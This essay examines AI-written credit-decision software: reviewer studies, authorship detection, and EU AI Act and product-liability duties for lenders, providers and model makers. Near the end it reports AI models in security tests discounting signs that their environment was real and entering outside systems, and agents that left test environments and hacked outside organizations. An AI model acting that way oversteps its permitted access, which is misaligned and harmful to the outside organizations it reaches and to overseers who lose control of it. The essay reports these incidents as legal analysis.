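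The most detailed evidence on review comes from one software company, where *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can inspect before it is merged into the program. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Their number had grown to 3.1 times the early-2025 level, while the pool of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

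| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review that included a human-written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Silent approvals ended up more than twice as common as reviews with a comment. Some of the silent approvers no doubt read the code carefully and had nothing to add. Developers also didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But that measure wouldn't catch a bad credit threshold, because a program that wrongly refuses people credit still runs without errors.

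Automated review may not relieve human reviewers much. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers and found that those who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in popular public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, and a human visibly took part in only 15.9%. These low rates shouldn't be blamed on the agents, because in repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, humans took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's.

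In these shared repositories, about 26% of human comments on the agents' work were commands to an agent, such as an instruction to fix the formatting, compared with under 2% of human comments on people's work. Duma and colleagues count nearly all the other comments as human review, including "lgtm", short for "looks good to me".

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. However, in 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had invoked the agent. Agents' work receives more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as an author checking their own work. The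 lender faces the same ambiguity if the employee who prompts the coding agent also signs the file.

Version C would also give the same employee a new file every month, so the effect of repetition matters. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people in *Habituation at the Gate*. Each person had reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. These comments were already short, with a median of 11 words according to *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026). Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains these changes, but they did not measure code quality. Approving more pull requests was reasonable if the agents' code improved over those seven months.

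Some evidence, though, suggests that people don't simply approve machine-written code without scrutiny. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The study covered 278,790 review conversations, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones, although the number of rounds didn't change.

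The decline in commenting may extend beyond AI-written code. Bodkin and colleagues studied public repositories of 224 organizations with AI projects and found that human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46% for those without. Reviewers had far more code to read in both cases.

None of these projects is much like a credit department, which has fewer changes to review and people who know lending. GitHub's records can miss reviews because someone can read a change without leaving a trace, whereas a bank's sign-off procedure leaves a record even if nobody read the file. Finding time to review is a problem in both places. At one minute per condition, an employee would need about 67 hours every month to read a file that had grown to 4,000 conditions.

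### What reviewers notice

An employee who reads every line may still miss faults. The experiments with human reviewers measured what reviewers paid attention to and preferred more than how well they found faults.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking study in which 32 practitioners from 20 organizations reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool. Participants looked at the labeled passages for longer, up to 60% longer when the code was complex. But their eye jumps, which get shorter when people read closely, stayed about the same length. The researchers planted faults in the files but chose not to score who found them. Fourteen participants used the prompt printed in the label, and some treated it as a requirement to check the code against.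 This is a good reason to keep prompts with the code.

Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, gave 111 master's students and 14 professionals two possible fixes for each of four real security flaws. Both fixes passed the relevant tests. After participants chose, the researchers told them that a person had written one fix and a language model the other, though models had written both. Participants were somewhat inclined to switch to the supposedly human fix, and a few admitted the bias, but most ignored the information. Because the participants chose between two plausible fixes, the experiment can't show how often they would have approved a bad one.

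Someone who only reads the code may also miss faults in credit rules. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a test with programs that broke conventions of their field. One calculated part-year insurance premiums with a fixed 365-day year, where the convention uses the actual number of days. Another applied a flat tax rate instead of brackets. Both look correct to a reader who doesn't know the convention. AI reviewers without a written specification caught between 0% and 100% of such faults, depending on the model family and how obscure the convention was.

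No humans took part as reviewers, and a credit officer would know many conventions that a programmer doesn't. But people face the same difficulty, because without a credit policy to check version C's file against, even a careful reader can only judge whether a condition seems sensible.

Bodkin and colleagues write that "approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless", and they propose testing comprehension directly. In their comprehension audits, independent auditors pick a piece of work and question the people responsible for it at short notice. Those people can't use AI to work out their answers. If they fail, any release that depends on the work has to wait. The audits sample only some of the work, which is enough to catch a widespread problem. If a quarter of all pieces would fail, 17 random audits are almost certain to include a failure:

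1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 0.99

If only 5% would fail, the same certainty takes 90 audits. The proposal is for AI companies and has no track record yet, but the lender could copy the idea with little effort by picking conditions at random and asking the employee who signed off on them to explain them. A good answer would show that the employee understood what they approved, but not that they chose the threshold.

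### Proving where a rule came from

Suppose an inspector arrives two years later and the lender insists its staff specified every condition. The inspector could look for labels on the code, logs of coding sessions, an inventory of AI components, or traces in the code itself.

Labels are easy to collect but incomplete. Bodkin and colleagues could trace AI use in only 17% of pull requests by mid-2026, which they call a lower bound. Labels of human authorship are also unreliable. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 pull requests from their human-written set because bots or AI agents had made them, which left 5,574. Yu and colleagues used 6,618 "human" pull requests for comparison, exactly the size of Duma and colleagues' set before the removal, so their comparison probably included some machine-made ones.

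Session logs are much better evidence, because they can show whether the employee typed "12 months" or the agent came up with it. They exist only if the tool recorded the session and the company kept the record, so a missing log doesn't prove that a person supplied the threshold. At the company that He and colleagues studied, some AI tools had no usage logs, and the logs that did exist counted AI-written lines per developer per month but didn't record which model a developer had used.

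An inventory of AI components lists the models and datasets in a product. For version D, the inventory could be empty and still accurate, because the product contains no model. The inventory would help only if it also listed the tools the lender used during development, and even then it would name the coding agent without showing which conditions came from it.

That leaves the code itself. Patterson, Wang and Faulkner (2026), in *HybridCodeAuthorship*, three researchers at the bank Capital One, want to locate AI-written lines partly for risk management. They had language models replace parts of human-written Python files and then ran two existing detectors on the result. The better one reached an F1 score of 0.56 on single lines and 0.48 on longer chunks. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged lines that a model really wrote, with recall, the share of model-written lines that the detector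 flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1. A detector scores 0.5 if it finds half of the model-written lines and half of the lines it flags are model-written.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, built a stronger detector from two versions of a small code model, one tuned on machine-written files and the other on human-written files. For each token it calculates

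score = log(probability under the machine version) − log(probability under the human version)

and then combines the scores over lines, blocks and whole files. A positive score means that the token is more typical of machine-written code. On Patterson and colleagues' files it raised the line-level F1 to 0.625. In the researchers' own test, with the alarm set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human files, it caught about 48% of the files that a model had written or changed.

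Editing makes detection much harder. The detector scored 86 on files that a model had rewritten from a description, 63 on human files that a model had reorganized, and 50 on human files in which a model had filled gaps. Calling every file human would score between 33 and 40. When a coding model supplies the 12 months, it is doing roughly the same thing as filling gaps in human work.

If models helped write 100 of 1,000 files, the detector would, at these rates, flag about 48 of those 100 and 9 of the 900 human-written ones. A flag would be right about five times in six, which is decent evidence. But the detector would miss the other 52 files, so an unflagged file could easily contain a model's work.

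Better detectors wouldn't solve the main problem, because they identify who typed the code, while the test in recital 12 is who defined the rule. These can be different, as when an employee retypes a threshold that a model suggested or has a model type one that the employee chose. A short condition such as `if debt / income > 0.40: refuse` would probably look the same whether a person or a model wrote it.

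Detection is no easier for prompts and written policies. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested two commercial detectors on academic abstracts. One detector flagged 64% to 80% of the abstracts that people had presumably written and a model had lightly polished, and the other flagged 38% to 49%. When full AI rewrites were run through tools that disguise AI writing, the detectors caught fewer than 4% of them. A detector could therefore flag a credit policy that an employee wrote and a model tidied up, but miss one that a model wrote and a tool disguised.

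### A duty to keep records that starts too late

The AI Act seems to solve this by requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to keep technical documentation of how they developed the system, including their use of outside tools. For version D, this documentation would show that a coding agent derived the conditions from past loans.

But the lender has to document how it built version D only if version D is an AI system, and whether it is one may depend on how the lender built it. A lender that decides its program is ordinary software has no duty under the Act to keep the records that could show otherwise.

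Companies usually make that decision themselves. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) had 78 practitioners at a company with more than 100,000 employees try a web tool for classifying systems under the Act. One early question is whether the system "infers responses rather than following only fixed rules". Version D follows only fixed rules, so its owner would probably answer no, and the tool would place it out of scope regardless of where the rules came from. This is a research tool, not official guidance, but the question is a natural way to simplify Article 3(1), and it is based on the finished-code view.

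Lenders also have an incentive to delete their prompts and drafts, because those records are evidence that could bring a lender's program under the Act. Without them, the lender can point to a clean list of conditions and a signature. Other laws may require some records anyway. EU cybersecurity law, for example, has its own traceability duties, though *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (Ludvigsen, 2025) argues that both language models and symbolic AI have trouble meeting them.

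Lawmakers could avoid this circularity by requiring a short record for any software that makes decisions in the listed high-risk uses, whether or not it counts as AI. The record would only need to identify the dated policy, named employee, dataset or model that each threshold came from. Colorado already bases its record-keeping duty on the decision, but doesn't require a record of who chose a threshold.

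Until then, the most useful evidence of human authorship is a specification written before the code. The lender has one for version B's debt limit but not for the 12-month figure, and for version D the inspector would find only the signature.

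## Who answers when a model-written part causes harm

An employee who approves a rule may not be its author, but somebody still has to answer for the damage the rule does. Suppose the lender's agent refuses an applicant because of a condition that a coding agent added last month. The applicant can't sue the coding agent. The AI Act and EU product liability law both place their duties on people and organizations, not programs. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data protection authority took the same position in February 2026. It held that the organization that deploys an agent and sets its purposes stays responsible, however independently the agent handles personal data.

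That leaves the organizations, and there can be several. Suppose the lender bought its agent from a software firm and then set up a coding agent to rewrite the rules, as in version C:

| Party | What it contributes | Usual position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The language model that reads payslips | Has the duties for general-purpose AI models |
| Software firm | The scaffold, with its prompts and first rule file, sold as a loan agent | Provider of the high-risk system |
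| Credit bureau | The tool that returns credit reports | Supplier to the provider |
| Lender | The decision to use the agent on applicants, and the monthly rewriting | Deployer, unless its changes make it the provider |
| Coding-model company | The coding agent that writes the new rules | Unclear, perhaps a supplier |

Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem. They argue that disclosure duties, on which the Act relies heavily, don't adequately deal with responsibility spread over so many parties.

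### How the lender can become the provider

The heaviest duties fall on the provider, so a lot depends on who that is. Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer or other third party takes over the provider's role if it does any of three things:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
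- changes the intended purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk

A lender that bought a general office assistant and used it for credit decisions would be changing the assistant's purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives a parallel case from recruiting, where a company builds a tool that ranks job applicants on top of a general chat system. The company becomes a provider because of the new purpose, even though it has not altered the chat system. He finds it much less clear whether the company becomes a provider when staff rank the candidates themselves and use the chat system only to summarize CVs.

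An agent may take on a new purpose that nobody chose. An employee might tell a general office agent to clear a backlog of email, and the agent might start rating the loan applications it finds there. Schnurr thinks Article 25 is poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behavior. Its wording assumes that some person or company modified the purpose, so even complete logs of what the agent did would not fill this gap.

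Once the lender becomes the provider, the software firm is no longer the provider of that system, but it must help the lender. The Digital Omnibus clarified that this means supplying enough technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The firm has no such duty if it clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A company that sells office assistants can therefore avoid the duty with a sentence in its terms, and a lender that ignores that sentence is not owed any help.

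The written agreement that the provider must have with its suppliers covers models, tools, services, components and processes "used or integrated in" the high-risk system. The credit bureau's query clearly falls within this list, but the coding agent is harder to classify. In version C it runs every month, so it could count as a process used in the system. In version D the lender has stopped using it, and only its output remains.

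The exemption for free and open-source tools doesn't cover general-purpose models. Read literally, the rule would require a company that publishes such a model for free to have an agreement with every lender that builds the model into a high-risk system, which is hard to imagine happening.

### Whether each monthly rewrite makes a new system

The lender in version C changes a high-risk system every month. Whether that makes it the provider depends on the definition of a substantial modification in Article 3(23), which has this structure:

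substantial modification = unforeseen change AND (compliance affected OR intended purpose changed)

A change is "unforeseen" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment. The purpose of the lender's agent stays the same from month to month, so April's rule file is a substantial modification only if it was unforeseen and affects compliance with requirements such as accuracy.

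The lender will answer that the rewriting was planned in advance. Article 43(4) gives this answer some support. For systems that keep learning in use, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the initial assessment. Schnurr adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the risk assessment.

A serious plan would list the facts the agent may use, the range of each threshold and the tests that a new file must pass. A plan that says only "a coding agent will update the rules every month" would allow any file the agent might write. Suppose the plan lets the debt limit move between 35% and 45% of income. A file with a limit of 38% would fit the plan, but one that adds a condition about postcodes would not. The added condition may well affect compliance too, because postcodes can stand in for ethnicity.

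The comparison is with the initial assessment, not last month's file, because small changes can add up. If the debt limit starts at 40% and falls by one point a month, no single change looks important, but the limit leaves the planned range in the sixth month.

Whether the rule file itself learns, given that a separate program replaces it, matters less here than it did for the definition of an AI system. If the coding agent belongs to the system, the system keeps learning and Article 43(4) applies. If it doesn't, the new file is an ordinary update, and Article 3(23) still exempts updates that the assessment foresaw. Either way, the lender needs a sufficiently specific plan, which has to be in the software firm's assessment if that firm is the original provider. If the firm sold a fixed rule file and the lender connected a coding agent on its own, the lender probably becomes the new provider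 with the first rewrite that affects compliance.

Schnurr lists several changes to a hiring system. Their status is still uncertain, and each has an obvious counterpart in lending. A company might retrain the system on the last twelve months of applications, and its accuracy might shift slightly between demographic groups. The company might adjust the scoring weights through the vendor's settings page, without new code or data. Or the vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. Schnurr proposes that the Commission publish lists of changes that do and don't count, as EU guidance for medical devices already does. As of June 2026, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines. Schnurr wrote for the think tank CERRE, whose members, including Apple and Microsoft, gave support or input to the series.

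Providers can reduce the number of new assessments by describing the planned changes broadly, which Schnurr calls a strategic choice. But a provider that lets the debt limit range from 10% to 90% has to show that the agent is accurate and fair across that whole range. A new assessment may also be less work than it sounds, because the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, doesn't require companies to repeat tests on aspects that the modification didn't change.

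A planned change in one part can also cause problems in another. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one program estimates the risk of surgery, and its score feeds a second program that advises on anesthesia and a third that sets alarm thresholds on the ward. A planned update makes the first program more accurate for elderly patients. The other two worked well with the old scores and may now perform worse, although nobody has changed them. Similarly, a new model that counted overtime as regular income would change the figures compared with every threshold in the lender's rule file. If the agent is one system, its provider has to check the combined effect, but if the parts are separate systems from separate vendors, each vendor might correctly report that it has made no substantial modification.

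### Drift that nobody can trace

A change to a rule file can be dated, but an agent's behavior can also shift without any release. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases. An agent that picks tools from a documented list, or looks up documents, is working as designed if the assessment covered those behaviors. An agent that updates its weights from use may have undergone a substantial modification if the assessment did not cover that. The hardest case is an agent that finds new ways to combine its tools, or builds up a memory that gradually changes how it works. For example, the lender's agent might keep notes from case to case and come to treat a missing payslip as a sign of fraud, with no change to its model or its rules.

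When an agent makes two different decisions, the provider needs to know whether they reflect random variation or a real shift in the agent's behavior. It can't tell unless it can restore the agent's earlier state and run the case again. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements of the AI Act". Their reasoning is persuasive because a provider that can't detect when its agent has left the assessed limits can't show that the agent is still within them.

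They are less convincing on timing, because in April 2026 they described the requirements as already binding, but the high-risk duties for lending don't begin until December 2027. So these requirements don't make an agent of this kind illegal today. A lender that wants to put one into service after the duties begin has about a year to make the agent's drift traceable.

Most of this gap concerns evidence, and engineering can narrow it. Nannini and colleagues recommend regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and policies, continuous comparison of its current behavior with the behavior that was assessed, automatic alarms, and a written procedure for deciding when a change is substantial. Version C's rule file is the easy part of the agent to track this way, because anyone can compare the March and April files line by line.

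Part of the gap would remain even with perfect records. EU product law took the idea of a substantial modification from physical goods and later applied it to software updates, which happen at a particular moment. Drift has no such moment, a mismatch that Nannini and colleagues call "the deepest structural tension in the current regulatory framework".

### Software as a product

Compliance with the AI Act is a matter between companies and regulators, so a person who wants compensation needs a different law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products whether or not they were careless. It covers products that reach the market or enter service from December 9, 2026.

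The Directive covers software as a product, whether or not it counts as AI and regardless of who wrote it, which avoids the dispute about version D. Suppose the lender offers a free app for uploading payslips, and a coding agent wrote the part that cleans up temporary files. A mistake in that code deletes an applicant's family photos. The applicant has to show that the app was defective and that the defect destroyed the photos, regardless of whether a person specified the faulty line.

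The lender is the manufacturer even if another company built the app, because the lender had the app made and put its own name on it. The applicant's claim doesn't depend on whether the lender's employees reviewed the code, although that matters under recital 12 of the AI Act.

The maker of a defective component is also liable if the product's manufacturer agreed to include it. According to the recitals of the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), injured people should be able to claim from either company. A language model that runs inside a product, or that the product calls over the internet and can't work without, probably counts as a component. The model's provider could then be liable alongside the lender.

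A provider has a stronger defense if its model only wrote the code and no longer runs. It can argue that it supplied a tool for making software, as the maker of a code editor does, and that the lender produced the component. The recitals also treat "the mere source code of software" as information, which is not a product. A claimant could reply that the coding agent is itself a defective product, but would then have to trace the deletion of the photos through the app to a fault in the agent. No court has decided this, and the answer depends on what it means to manufacture a component. Switching off the model could therefore free a company from liability, just as it could take version D outside the AI Act.

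### Proving a defect, and defending against the claim

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its ability to keep learning after release. The European Parliament and Council add that a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm it causes. A company therefore gains little by arguing that nobody planned what its agent did.

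Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That is hard for someone outside the company, so there are several ways to make it easier:

| If the claimant shows that | the court |
|---|---|
| the claim is plausible | orders the company to disclose relevant evidence it has |
| the company failed to disclose that evidence | presumes a defect |
| the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this damage | presumes a defect |
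| an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use | presumes a defect |
| proof is excessively difficult, for example for technical reasons, but a defect or causal link is likely | presumes the defect, the link or both |

The company can try to rebut each presumption. In a claim about an AI system, the claimant doesn't have to explain how the system works or why that makes the claim hard to prove.

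Whether the presumption about safety rules applies can depend on the AI Act's definition of an AI system. For example, model-written rules might control pressure in a city's gas network, where a fault could physically injure residents. If the rules are a high-risk AI system and can't log their operation as the Act requires, an injured resident can use that failure to establish a presumed defect. If the same rules are ordinary software, the Act's requirements don't apply, and the resident has to rely on other safety law or another presumption. Readable rules may also make it harder to argue that proof is excessively difficult, though an expert can point to the faulty line.

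Disclosure covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal." A court can order a company to compile existing evidence into a new document, but if the company never kept the prompts and drafts for its model-written code, there may be nothing to hand over. The deleted photos are enough for the applicant, who doesn't need to know who chose the faulty line. The missing records matter more when the lender has paid and wants to recover money from a supplier.

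At that stage, authorship matters again. A component's maker escapes liability if the defect came from the instructions that the product's manufacturer gave it. If a court treated the coding-model company as such a maker, the prompt would be the instruction. A log showing that the lender's employee had asked for every file in the folder to be deleted would settle the matter in the coding company's favor. A log showing that the agent chose the folder by itself would point the other way. Contracts can't limit what either company owes to the injured person. (A manufacturer can, however, agree not to claim its money back from a small firm that supplied the software.)

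Manufacturers can also argue that the product was not defective when they released it. This defense is weak for software because it fails if the defect came from an update within the manufacturer's control. If April's rewrite introduced the deletion, the lender cannot rely on proof that March's version was harmless. A substantial modification also restarts the ten-year period for claims. Under the recitals, the modification dates from when it is "actually made", including through an AI system's continuous learning. Liability law therefore has a rule for dating drift, but a court would still need evidence of when the behavior changed.

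Another defense is that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. A simple test would reveal a line that deletes the wrong folder, so this defense would hardly help the lender. It might help the maker of a neural network whose failure no known method could have revealed. However, member states may keep or introduce rules that remove the defense in some cases.

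### The refused applicant gets nothing

The Directive does not help the person the lender is most likely to harm. It covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological damage), property damage, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The European Parliament and Council state that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination should not trigger liability by themselves. An applicant could get compensation for deleted photos but not for a wrongly refused mortgage, even if the agent flagged their deposits because of a foreign-sounding name, as models did in the tests by Toles and colleagues.

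Nannini and colleagues seem to overlook that the Directive does not cover purely economic loss. Their example of strict liability under the Directive is an advisory agent that uses stale data and recommends a sale that costs its client a lot of money. That client would have to rely on contract law or another national rule instead.

The gap comes from how the Directive defines damage, so better records would not close it. The Directive could not cover a refused loan even if the bank sold its lending software. It could apply if an internal tool destroyed a customer's private data, because a company that develops a product for its own use is also a manufacturer, and using the product for the first time in a business counts as putting it into service. Only individuals can claim, so a business that loses records or money because of another company's agent has to seek compensation by other means.

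The refused applicant might still get compensation under the GDPR, which the Directive leaves untouched, if the lender broke the rules on automated decisions. National laws on contracts, discrimination and negligence also still apply. A model-written rule causes the most trouble in a negligence claim, because the applicant usually has to prove that somebody was careless. The employee may have approved a plausible file, the coding-model company never handled a loan, and the software firm sold a different set of rules.

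The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive for claims of this kind in 2022. It would have allowed courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, to presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so later that year. The directive would have helped applicants in versions A to C. But it used the AI Act's definition of an AI system, so someone refused by version D might still have had to argue about whether a list of conditions can infer, as the definition requires.

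### Dividing the blame between a model and its surroundings

Courts and companies have already had to decide whether a failure came from a model or from the parts around it. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. Sun and colleagues report that the court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that components of their system had elicited the output. On this reasoning, developers who write the prompts and build the scaffold are responsible for the output they elicit from someone else's model.

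That is sensible when people made those choices. But it was a criminal case, and we can infer little about compensation in Europe from one conviction. The case also leaves open what would happen if a coding agent had written the prompt and the developers had never read it. Releasing the app would still be enough to make them liable without fault, but a criminal court might look more closely at what they knew.

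Some companies use the same distinction to defend themselves. Clearview AI, a US company, built a facial recognition system with up to three billion images. When regulators objected on privacy grounds, the company answered that its algorithm was neutral because it was separate from the database. Clearview kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to differences in privacy law, so the case is weak evidence that the argument works.

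xAI gave a similar explanation in July 2025, after its chatbot Grok had posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. The company's public apology blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot and described the cause as independent of the underlying language model. Outdated instructions had returned with the update, including one that told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct. By the boundary that Sun and colleagues draw, those instructions do belong to the system and not the model. Still, an instruction like that has its effect only through the weights, and a differently trained model might have followed it without praising Hitler. For xAI the distinction changed little, because it supplied both parts. If another company had built the bot on xAI's model, the same explanation would have shifted the blame to that company, and outsiders would have had trouble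 checking it.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic blamed both the test setup and its models for four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic also judged the models' conduct misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. This is a company's account of its own product, but it is more credible than one that clears the model entirely.

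Sometimes an agent's results differ between settings even though its model and scaffold are the same. Gardhouse and colleagues describe trials in which Claude ran an office vending machine. With better models and oversight tools, including a second agent as "CEO", it did much better at Anthropic's offices than in an earlier trial. The same system then lost more than 1,000 dollars at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console. The people around it were different, and users could easily manipulate it. To divide such a loss, a court would have to decide whether the maker should have expected users like that, and it could not do so from the logs alone.

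### Harm during testing

The incidents with Claude happened in tests, so they also raise the question of how the law treats testing. Google and OpenAI have reported similar incidents. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, but not "testing in real-world conditions". Schnurr points out that providers of high-risk systems have a regulated route for such tests, while providers of general-purpose models seem to have none. His examples are deliberate tests, such as public comparison sites and previews for selected customers. A test that was meant to stay in a simulation but accidentally reached real companies is even harder to classify.

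Since August 2026, the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, has been able to ask a provider to restrict a model on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. Soares (2026) found in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that experts disagree about whether these powers reach a model that is still in testing. The Commission told Soares that providers of the most advanced models have duties "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also thinks the legal powers exist and that the AI Office mainly lacks political backing, resources and expertise.

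Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, sees no clear consensus. He told Soares that the Act is product legislation centered on placing a product on the market and putting it into service. Neither has happened to a model still in testing, even if it has interacted with real systems. The two positions are partly compatible, because a provider can have a duty to manage the risks of an unreleased model even if the AI Office has no obvious way to recall a model that was never on the market.

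Gori also mentions a product liability defense for cases where a product left the manufacturer's control against the manufacturer's will. He asks whether it is enough for a company to say it didn't want the incident to happen, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one. The recitals of the Product Liability Directive suggest a narrower reading, since they refer to "a person other than" the manufacturer causing the product to leave. That would cover a thief who copies the weights but not a model that acts beyond its test, because a model isn't a person. Most of the known victims are companies, which can't claim under the Directive anyway.

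These doubts arise because nobody has tested these powers, and a decision by the AI Office or a court could resolve them without a new law. Such a decision may come soon. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations.

The investigators will also need evidence, which they may not get. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report the Act required about an incident in May, when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of code. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin warned her that a provider can respond to an order by saying it has fixed the problem, or has shut the model down and switched to another. He would rather have regulators clarify in advance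 what they can require, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer has dealt with the fault.
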